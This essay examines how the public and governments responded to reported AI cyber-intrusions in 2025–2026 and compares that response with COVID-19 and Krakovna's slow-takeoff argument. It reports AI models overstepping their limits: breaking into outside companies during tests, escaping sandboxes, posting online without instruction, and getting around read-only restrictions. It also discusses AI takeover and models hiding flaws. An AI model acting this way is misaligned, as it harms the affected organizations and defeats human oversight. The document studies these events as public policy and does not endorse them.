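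Whether people accept that an AI was behind an attack depends largely on who presents the evidence. An admission is persuasive when it hurts the party that makes it, as OpenAI's did, and it also helps if the victim agrees. Without either, each side may have to hear the finding from people it already trusts. Choosing the investigators before an attack would also help. Under international aviation rules, when an airliner crashes abroad, the country that built it and the country whose airline flew it can both send representatives to the investigation. Both countries can then see the evidence for themselves, though they may still disagree about what it means.

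People who agree on the facts may still disagree about what to blame. The security expert Jake Williams said of the Hugging Face intrusion that a model able to do such things "was not fully contained in a sandbox" (an isolated test environment), and called this a failure of control. On that view, a careless company was to blame. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy saw the same events as evidence that AI models are unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable. The two explanations are compatible, but they point to different remedies. People who hear only the first may conclude that OpenAI needs to contain its models better and that AI poses no wider threat.

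The hardest case would be an attack that crosses a border between rival countries. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese state bank instead of an American company, OpenAI could truthfully have said that they did it by accident during a hacking test, but to Beijing that would have sounded like a cover story. The evidence would have been on American servers, and American officials might have refused to share details of an unreleased model that can hack. The RAND players wanted the United States to set up a back channel with China before any such crisis. The channel would be most useful if the two governments had also agreed on what records each would show the other, since a phone call alone would give China little reason to believe the explanation.

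## How people and governments reacted to the AI warnings of 2025 and 2026

In the eleven months from November 2025, companies and security researchers repeatedly disclosed cases of AI breaking into computer systems, sometimes on a person's orders and sometimes not. All were warning shots in the broad sense. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter essay from early August 2026, argues that officials and the press ignored nearly all the early ones. The table includes the cases the essay discusses and one later case.

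| Date | What happened | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports that a Chinese state hacking group used its Claude model for 80–90% of the work in several successful operations | Front-page news, then a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | An attacker uses Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies | Very little |
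| April 2026 | Anthropic discloses that its Mythos model escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages without instruction | Little for the escape, but the model's hacking skill alarms American officials |
| July 1 | The security firm Sysdig describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attacker that apparently runs on AI from start to finish | A handful of specialist outlets |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models broke into Hugging Face | International news, and letters from Congress and fifteen state attorneys general within two weeks |
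| July 30 and August 6 | Anthropic reports that its models broke into three outside organizations during tests, and Meta then reports a case of its own | The European Commission questions Anthropic as well as OpenAI |
| September 18 | Google says a Gemini model got into three real companies' systems during a test | National newspapers cover it, amid a debate about slowing AI down |

The July intrusion seems to have done much less damage than the breaches in Mexico, but far more people in power reacted to it. The attacker in Mexico stole hundreds of millions of records from agencies that included the tax and election authorities, and some of the records were about victims of domestic violence. The security firm Dragos later found that Claude had also done most of the technical work in a break-in at a large Mexican water utility. The attackers had no plan to interfere with the physical equipment.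 Claude identified the systems that run it anyway and worked out a way in, but the attempt failed.

Other incidents got no attention because nobody outside the company knew about them. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents allowed only to read a German developers' wiki got around its restrictions and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to collect tips for their task. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* covered the case in September, when it became public. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that people learned of the July intrusion only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Which warnings the public knows about therefore depends partly on what companies decide to tell people.

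### Why the July intrusion got through

Digital Spirits argues that officials reacted in July, after ignoring so much else, because a machine escaping from a laboratory makes a good story and because people with authority presented it as important. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an announcement about their incidents. By contrast, Anthropic had described Mythos's escape deep inside a 244-page document. It never issued a dedicated alert about the Mexican breaches, so the details came from less well-known security firms.

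The first case in the table is a problem for this explanation. Anthropic itself disclosed the Chinese campaign, and newspapers put it on their front pages, but the biggest response in Washington was one hearing. Anthropic's authority seems to have drawn attention for a few weeks but led to very little action.

Mythos is also a problem for the essay's argument. The essay counts it as a missed warning, which is fair about the escape, but the model's skill at finding security flaws worried national security officials and financial regulators, as Kahn and Forlini recount in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). In early June President Trump ordered the government to strengthen its networks against AI-powered attacks, and invited companies to hand over new models for testing 30 days before release. Later that week the government put export controls on Mythos and its public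 version, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees, until the government lifted the controls two weeks later. The controls were probably the toughest step the federal government took against an AI company all year. They came before the July intrusion, in response to a demonstration of what a model could do.

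The July case also differed from the earlier ones in several ways. Nobody had ordered the attack, the victim and the culprit were both well-known companies, and the models had found and used a previously unknown software flaw, which may partly explain the reaction, according to the essay. The attack also came three months after Mythos. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the intrusion might not lead to regulation on its own, but that American regulators had by then had several wake-up moments. There are too few incidents, and too many differences between them, to tell which difference mattered most.

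Attribution probably helped as well. Until OpenAI came forward, an angry official had nobody to write to.

The research firm Engagious came close to testing the effect of authority directly. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes small focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who reacted to a script about AI risk. On July 28 and 29, the script's reason for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the sessions on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the executives with a plain account of the Hugging Face intrusion. Participants in these sessions found catastrophic risks much more plausible, and many were horrified.

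Most of the focus group participants had not heard of the intrusion, although more than three weeks had passed since OpenAI's admission. A few dozen people can't represent a country. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and was looking for a message that would build support for regulation. But the result suggests that the July incident was noticed mainly by officials and people who follow technology, and that a concrete event persuades ordinary people better than a famous person's opinion.

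Famous people do help news travel. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on September 20, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news. Even if the essay is right about how a warning reaches people, it could be wrong about what convinces them.

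### What the polls measured

Polling suggests that the incidents did not change many minds. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,506 American adults over the six days ending October 5, 2026, 62% of the 3,526 registered voters thought AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. The share was about the same in August 2025, before any of the incidents in the table, according to the broadcaster CNA.

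That number depends heavily on the question's wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) got a higher figure at around the same time by asking about concern. Public First's poll for Politico offered several levels of risk, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the breakdown. The Pulse of NH reports a lower figure for a question about a *high* risk.

| Poll of Americans, 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
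|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, published September 30 | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Public First, September 13–15, 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or poses a significant or moderate risk of doing so | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 30 to October 5, 3,526 voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |
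| Public First, leaving out "moderate" | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or poses a significant risk of doing so | 37% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | AI's growth brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

The polls agree more than they seem to. About a third of Americans appear to think the danger is large, and roughly another quarter think it is real but moderate. So a journalist could truthfully report either that most Americans fear AI could destroy humanity or that most don't see a high risk of it.

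Comparing different pollsters over time is even riskier. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans said in May 2026 that AI was developing too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a figure of 64% from an AP-NORC poll published in October. The gap probably arose because the two organizations asked different people in different ways, not because people became calmer after AI models started breaking into companies.

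Some poll results did change. Between the two Reuters/Ipsos surveys, the share of voters who think the US government should not use AI to choose military targets rose from 49% to 57%. That is too large a change to be chance, but the question was about how governments use AI rather than a threat from AI itself. The share of Americans who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September. That rise may be only noise, since the September poll alone had a margin of error of three points.

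Other increases came before the July intrusion, so it can't explain them. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28. Among people under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI had risen from 39% in 2024 to 55%. Among all adults it was 52%, the same as in 2023. The biggest jump in Pew's series, from 38% to 52%, came between 2022 and 2023, when people were getting to know ChatGPT. That fits Barnett's view that a visible improvement in AI can worry people before it does much harm.

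A survey by Bentley University and Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported the result about a week after OpenAI's admission, so the interviews probably predate the admission. Attitudes had been improving for two years before the rise (Gallup, 2026), so part of the rise was a return to old worries.

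Average worry about AI can also stay flat while some groups' views change. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If worry about AI becomes a sign of which party someone supports, new evidence may do less to persuade the other side.

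Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the July intrusion. In September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Like the steady 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos polls, this is evidence that the summer's events did not transform public opinion. But people may have reacted without changing their answers. Someone who was slightly worried in 2025 and very worried in 2026 would give the same answer to the Reuters/Ipsos question both times. People who already believed that AI could get out of control would also have learned little from seeing it happen.

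Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, found a similar pattern. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. It would be hard for any government to do both without an agreement with China.

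After the testing incidents, YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible for such cases. Some 56% blamed the company that built and deployed the AI, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government and 7% the company whose systems the AI had entered. Similarly, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for the damage, and only 24% favored self-regulation. This is a sensible view of who should pay, but people might say much the same about a chemical spill, and they could hold this view without suspecting that future models might be harder to control.

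### A false alarm in November

In November 2026 many people suspected AI of causing a series of outages, though there was no evidence that it had. Microsoft's email service failed on November 12. The next day, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had outages on November 16, as did Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency on November 17.

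The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or came from a cyberattack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI was not involved. But AI was indirectly involved in at least one outage. In October it had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the NSA's system went down while staff were patching them.

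Official reassurance was not very convincing. Trump said "It's fine", but the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) quotes a technology executive who counted several successive explanations for the grounding of flights, from a copper wire to a router. Four days after the grounding, the transportation secretary said the root cause was still unclear. Marcus Rogers, a computer forensics expert at Purdue University, asked how companies could rule out an attack if they didn't know the cause.

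Invented figures can illustrate Rogers's question. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance of an attack, and that officials would deny it 95% of the time if there were no attack and 80% of the time if there were one. A denial should then lower their estimate only to about 9%. Officials would have told people more by waiting until they had evidence and then publishing it.

People also disagreed about whether there had been an unusual number of failures. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) quotes an official at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, who said that outages that week were up only "a little bit" compared with the previous 52 weeks. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) reports that the researcher Rohit Krishnan calculated that the run of outages was probably the worst since August 2013. Both can be right if there were about as many failures as usual but more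 of them hit services that millions of people use.

The same executive called pure coincidence across so many critical systems "statistically improbable", but that depends on how often such failures normally happen. If major outages occur independently and average one a week, the chance of six or more in a given week is about 1 in 1,700. Over 13 years, or 676 weeks, the chance of at least one such week is about one in three. If outages average one every two weeks, that 13-year chance falls to about 1%. People also look harder for failures once they suspect a pattern, and trouble signing in to Marriott's website might not have made national news a month earlier.

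Shoppers in the United States and Britain rushed to buy generators and emergency supplies, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. In *America's outages expose a crisis of trust*, the columnist Dalia Al-Aqidi describes false warnings of a nationwide blackout and links the anxiety to many years of low trust in the federal government. Some of the speculation about AI may have been deliberate. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* cites reports that automated social media accounts spread it.

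Most people in the August focus groups hadn't noticed an escape by real AI agents, while a faulty router and some software bugs sent others out to buy generators. People probably reacted more strongly to the November failures because they missed flights and couldn't reach their money, whereas hardly anyone outside Hugging Face lost anything they could see in July. The 2021 shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline had also shown that people react when an event disrupts their daily lives.

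Many people blamed AI first for the November outages, which counts against the pessimistic view that people will blame anything but AI. But if the public suspects AI whenever computers fail, its suspicion is little help in identifying the failures AI really caused, and a government may learn to discount it. The Cato Institute worries that such false alarms will push politicians toward heavy-handed regulation or bans. False alarms could equally lead people to dismiss the next report of an AI attack, though it is too early to know whether either has happened. There was also a real threat that week. On November 13, the day flights were grounded, the FBI warned that attackers had been using an AI hacking tool called ARTEX against organizations worldwide since at least August.

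### What governments and companies did

By early December 2026, there was widespread concern about AI and a fair amount of policy, but it is hard to find much that qualifies as mobilization. Unlike concern, policy commits people to something, but it can still fall well short of mobilization.

The first American responses to the July intrusion were requests for information. On August 3 the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called Altman in for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general called the incident "unprecedented and alarming" and demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant data, even though a president of their own party opposed strict rules. These letters took little effort to write, but investigations often start this way.

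Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On September 12 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown. He warned that without one, large numbers of AI agents acting together might gain control of the internet within a year, perhaps in as little as six months. The journalist Joana Soares reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea of a slowdown.

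China and the United States, the two governments that matter most for a slowdown, both reacted badly, each seeing a warning about AI as a plan to help the other. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) describes both reactions. Amodei had said that pacing AI development globally would need China's cooperation, but he had also urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. China's foreign ministry called this fearmongering, and a state newspaper described his essay as a Cold War playbook. Trump called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

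Trump then softened somewhat. Around the end of September six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to voluntary safety principles. They promised to work with independent auditors who would check whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, but CNA notes that the agreement states no consequences for companies that don't comply. Trump had called AI risks a "hoax" in September, but in early October he announced a task force under Clayton, the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). A White House official said its job was to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI. A task force with that purpose could speed AI up as easily as restrain it. In *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026), Bloomberg reported that Trump had told foreign leaders that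 AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

The European Union already had a law to use, and the European Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce it in August. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By mid-October, the office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient and sent both formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

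Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the EU's AI Act reaches in such cases. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required the companies to report the July intrusion but might not require them to report future ones. Toner, by contrast, had written in July that no existing policy on frontier AI would have required anyone to alert the public or a government.

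China was planning for a loss of control before any of these incidents. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, traces the concern to a government safety framework of September 2024, which said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control". Official outlets also emphasized China's role in the Hugging Face case. On July 23, People's Daily Online's *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (2026) compared the incident to *The Terminator*, and its headline said that a Chinese AI had helped deal with it. Hugging Face had indeed used a Chinese model to analyze the attack. But Chinese models have had similar failures. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of a British government test environment.

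Several of the year's measures would probably have happened without the July intrusion. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, took effect in January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes a state law that sets a 72-hour reporting limit from January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed the first state requirement for annual independent audits, starting in 2028, in July, but the legislature had already passed it. Trump's June order and the export controls followed Mythos. The AI Office gained its powers on a schedule the EU had set years earlier. The August letters were clearly a response to the July intrusion. The events of September are harder to attribute to it, because by then Anthropic, Meta and Google had also reported cases, an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned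 over the risk of extinction, and midterm elections were approaching.

The company response that looks most like a sacrifice was Anthropic's decision to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. He also proposed laws that would require outside testing, let governments block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A delay at one company gains little time because its competitors carry on and its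 own smaller research continues.

Governments would have to agree on any rules that cover everyone. Also on November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to commit to keeping humans in control of AI. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China. Xi has already endorsed the principle of human control, and about eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for their government to ensure human control. Disclosure and independent checks will be harder to agree on, because they would require each country to let rivals learn about its failures.

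## What the response to COVID-19 shows

The AI incidents of 2026 did little harm that the public could see, so they show little about how people respond once a threat starts killing people. COVID-19 had killed about 1.1 million people in the United States alone by May 2023. It was also undeclared, with ambiguous early signs and a disputed origin, and each government had to decide for itself how seriously to take it. Most decided slowly, then did more than almost anyone would have predicted.

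### An alarm that few governments acted on

Governments already had the kind of alarm for epidemics that Grace wants people to build for AI. After SARS, a related virus, killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, countries revised the International Health Regulations. The revised regulations let the head of WHO declare a "public health emergency of international concern" if an outbreak meets at least two of four conditions, such as being unusual and likely to spread across borders.

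*COVID-19* (2021) reconstructs the first weeks of the pandemic. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response wrote the report at the request of WHO's member states.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 24, 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan send a laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who isn't responding to the usual treatments |
| December 30–31 | City officials warn hospitals, the press reports it, and WHO learns of the outbreak by three separate routes |
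| January 5, 2020 | WHO alerts all governments |
| January 11 | The genome of the virus becomes public |
| January 20 | Chinese experts confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| January 22–23 | WHO's emergency committee is split over declaring an emergency, and Wuhan locks down |
| January 30 | WHO declares an emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| March 11 | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

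Noticing the outbreak took only about a week, but recognizing the danger took much longer. By the end of December there were signs that the disease was spreading between people, but WHO waited for firmer evidence when it could have told governments to assume that it was. Even after WHO issued its highest alert on January 30, most governments did little until March. The Independent Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". WHO's description of the outbreak as a pandemic in March had no legal effect, because the International Health Regulations did not define the word. Many countries acted at around that time, but their hospitals were also filling up, so it is hard to say how much the word mattered.

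The report gives two reasons for the delay. Governments didn't fully grasp the threat or know how to respond, and while the consequences were uncertain, waiting seemed less damaging than acting. But reported cases outside China rose from 98 on January 30 to about 37,000 on March 11, doubling roughly every five days, though wider testing explains some of the increase. At that rate, cases multiply by 64 in the 30 days a government might spend confirming the danger.

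WHO could have declared the emergency eight days earlier, according to PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts*. But the actual declaration led to so little preparation that an earlier one might not have helped much. WHO's committee advised governments to find and isolate cases and trace their contacts, but few governments had decided in advance how they would respond to a declaration. An agreed threshold for dangerous AI could fail in the same way if nobody has agreed on what happens when a system crosses it.

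Some governments did act early. The Independent Panel reviewed 28 countries and found that South Korea, Singapore, Vietnam and New Zealand were among those that tried hardest to contain the virus. After SARS, governments in East and Southeast Asia had set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak. This is good evidence that a disaster can lead governments to prepare for a later one, at least in the places it affects. New Zealand, which SARS barely affected, shows that a country can also learn from what happens elsewhere.

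Most countries had not learned much from others, though. In the decade or so after the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 panels and commissions wrote 16 reports on improving preparedness, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations. The United States ranked first on a leading preparedness index, but neither that index nor similar measures predicted which countries would do well, because they gave too little weight to political leadership and public trust.

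### Half the world at home

By early April 2020, governments had asked or ordered about 3.9 billion people, half the world's population, to stay at home, according to a count by the news agency AFP. By the end of the year, the International Monetary Fund put governments' financial support at nearly $14 trillion, including loans and guarantees. This mobilization began less than three months after WHO first alerted governments, and no mobilization over AI has come close to its scale.

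Vaccines also came quickly. Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2, 2020, 326 days after the genome became public. The previous record was about four years, for mumps. In April 2020, public health experts had considered it optimistic to expect a vaccine in 12 to 18 months. The United States helped by spending heavily, with one federal agency committing $14 billion to vaccines, treatments and tests by November.

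The first money for vaccines came much earlier, from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a nonprofit. It was founded in 2017, after an Ebola epidemic, to fund vaccines against diseases that might cause the next one. It was backing COVID-19 vaccine candidates by January 20, 2020, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases and WHO had not yet declared an emergency. It could act that early because it already had the money and the responsibility, and didn't have to convince the public first.

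That is encouraging, because a small organization with money and permission to spend it could start work on a response to an AI threat before most people recognize the threat. But hardly anyone minds if a nonprofit funds a vaccine that turns out to be unnecessary. Closing schools or stopping a company from training its next model would need much wider agreement.

### Whether unity came first

In the United States, people disagreed about COVID-19 from the start of the pandemic. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, based on a survey from March 2020, found that Democrats were already more worried than Republicans and more likely to say they had changed their behavior.

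Smartphone location data shows a similar gap. Gollwitzer and colleagues (2020) used data from about 15 million phones in 3,025 counties to measure how much people cut their movements and visits to non-essential businesses between March 9 and May 29, 2020 (summarized in Johns Hopkins' *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*). Counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 distanced 14% less than those that had voted for Hillary Clinton. The gap grew over those weeks and remained while stay-at-home orders were in force. Counties differ in many other ways, but party predicted distancing better than population density, income or the number of local cases.

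One possible reason for the partisan gap is that the virus reached Democratic areas first. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* found that it initially hit Democratic-leaning cities with many international connections, so Republicans elsewhere could reasonably have seen less danger around them. If that were the main reason, the gap should have closed once the virus reached Republican areas. But *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023), which combined phone data with 13,334 survey responses, found that the gap lasted until at least February 2021 and persisted even among people at heightened risk of death. This is evidence against the hope that people will agree about a danger when it threatens their own lives, though most political leaders would get better advice than the average voter.

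Leaders may also have divided people. The Independent Panel found that leaders who dismissed the evidence weakened trust in health measures and made people less willing to follow them. Experts cited in Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) say that President Jair Bolsonaro's denial of the danger and his conflicts with health officials undermined advice on prevention in Brazil.

By May 2021, 74% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 57% of Republicans said they had received a vaccine, according to *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics*. Since independents were much closer to Republicans than to Democrats, the partisan gap may have had as much to do with Democrats being unusually willing as with Republicans being unusually reluctant.

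The gap in deaths appeared later than the gap in behavior. *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) linked voter records to 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021, then estimated how far deaths during the pandemic exceeded the number expected from earlier years.

| Period | Excess deaths, Republicans | Excess deaths, Democrats | Gap, adjusted for age and state |
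|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021, before all adults could get a vaccine | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 percentage points |
| April to December 2021, when they could | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 percentage points |

The gap in the bottom row is too large to be chance, unlike the one in the top row. It came mainly from Ohio and was larger in counties where fewer people had received a vaccine. Wallace and colleagues didn't know which individuals had been vaccinated, so another difference between the parties, such as underlying health, could explain part of the gap, but only if it hardly mattered before vaccines were available. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* likewise found that politics became a consistently significant predictor of mortality only after 2020.

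Republicans didn't die at a higher rate than Democrats in 2020, even though they appear to have distanced less that spring. The most likely explanation is that distancing also protects neighbors, while a vaccine mainly protects the person who takes it. Before vaccines, people who distanced were still in danger if others in their county didn't. In that first year, excess deaths were generally higher in counties that later had low vaccination rates, and they were about equally high for Republicans and Democrats in those counties.

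Governments also competed with each other almost from the beginning. By April 2020, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies or medicines. In a 2020 BMJ article, Anthony So and Joshua Woo added up the vaccine doses that governments had reserved by mid-November of that year. High-income countries, with 14% of the world's population, had reserved 51% of the doses, more than six times as many per person as everyone else. In May 2021, the panel that had investigated the pandemic called on the richest countries to donate a billion doses to the poorest (Medical Xpress, 2021).

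People showed some unity early in the pandemic. They moved around less in both Republican and Democratic counties, and voters in several countries briefly rallied behind their leaders. But people disagreed about the danger even while they acted alike, and that disagreement led to more deaths once the most important protection was a vaccine that each person could refuse.

### What governments changed afterward

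COVID-19 was the worst pandemic in a century and a very clear warning about the next one. On May 20, 2025, WHO's member states adopted the first Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty. But they postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, along with the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. According to Gazeta News, drug companies that took part would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their output during a pandemic. Countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is finished.

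A ninth round of talks on the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to WHO's Pandemic Agreement ended on November 13, 2026, without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators made significant progress and plan three more sessions between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that they now hope to finish in time for a meeting in May 2027, which will be more than seven years after the first COVID-19 cases.

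The vaccine hoarding helps explain the delay. Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026) reports that rich and developing countries still disagree about how the sharing system would work. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, recalled that too many countries had to wait for COVID-19 vaccines while others got far more than they needed. A country that hands over samples of a new virus has to trust that it will get vaccines in return. The American and Soviet plans for controlling the atomic bomb failed over a similar problem.

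The United States won't be part of the system. It completed its withdrawal from WHO on January 22, 2026, and its health department (HHS) gave WHO's handling of COVID-19 as one of the reasons. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) says the world lost "critical weeks" because WHO declared the emergency and the pandemic too late. The United States had provided about 20% of WHO's operating budget and left with $278 million in unpaid dues, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. WHO replied that the withdrawal made both the United States and the world less safe.

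The American complaint has some basis, since the Independent Panel also thought the alarm system was too slow. But most of the delay came after the alarm. The United States restricted travel from China a day after WHO declared an emergency, yet Trump did not declare a national emergency until March 13, six weeks later. Most countries concluded from this failure that they needed a stronger agreement, but the United States, WHO's largest funder, decided to leave the organization.

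### Krakovna's analogy

Early in the pandemic, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna wrote about what it implied for AI in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). "Takeoff" is the period in which AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That would still be far faster than any economic growth in history, but people would have some time to respond.

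People who hope for a slow takeoff expect three advantages: institutions could learn from problems with weaker AIs, they could act on warning signs, and people would have time to agree that the problem was serious. Krakovna argues that the world had all three with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. Countries had learned from SARS, but some of those lessons didn't apply because the new virus also spread through people without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning and mostly failed to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing, which would have been cheap. As late as March 2020, people were calling the virus "just like the flu". Anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before there was agreement and risk looking panicky. Krakovna expects the same with AI and concludes that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one.

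One commenter objected that COVID-19 caused many unfamiliar problems at once, such as broken supply chains and the first long stay-at-home orders in most of the United States. The commenter argued that the underlying causes of misalignment might change little as AIs become more powerful, so people could study them in weak systems. Others replied that a mask shortage is easy to predict in a pandemic, and that some countries did well with the same information as everyone else. The first commenter accepted that governments had also failed at problems they already knew about. The objection is also weak because a strong AI might hide flaws that a weak one shows openly, in which case studying weak systems would teach people less than they hoped.

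Another commenter thought the pandemic resembled a *fast* takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly and spread worldwide within months. In a slow takeoff, the commenter argued, AI would be in use throughout the economy long before it became dangerous, so people could hardly overlook it. But the world had already seen SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika before COVID-19. Krakovna partly agreed with the objection, saying that the response in 2020 is a better guide to AI progress that takes months, while the failure to prepare in the years before is a better guide to a slow takeoff. Krakovna also doubted that familiarity with AI would make people worry about it. Someone with a household robot might say that it has never tried to take over the world, so the fears must be overblown.

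Most governments took about two months to act against COVID-19. That was too slow for the virus, but it would be quick enough for AI if the danger took years to develop. If the danger took six months to a year, the timescale in Amodei's September warning, a two-month delay would use up between a sixth and a third of the available time. With AI, there may also be nothing like filling hospitals to make governments act.

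Another objection was that AI safety is about preventing dangerous systems from ever being released, so the fair comparison is with what governments did to prevent pandemics before 2020. Governments did no better at prevention, since they ignored many recommendations.

Governments did seem to improve with practice, though practice may help most when a new warning resembles the previous one. In a later comment, Krakovna noted that governments generally responded faster to the Omicron variant in late 2021 than to the original virus. But some of the faster measures were useless. Britain and Canada banned travel from certain countries when Omicron was already spreading at home. A year earlier, the British government had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because it didn't want to cancel Christmas.

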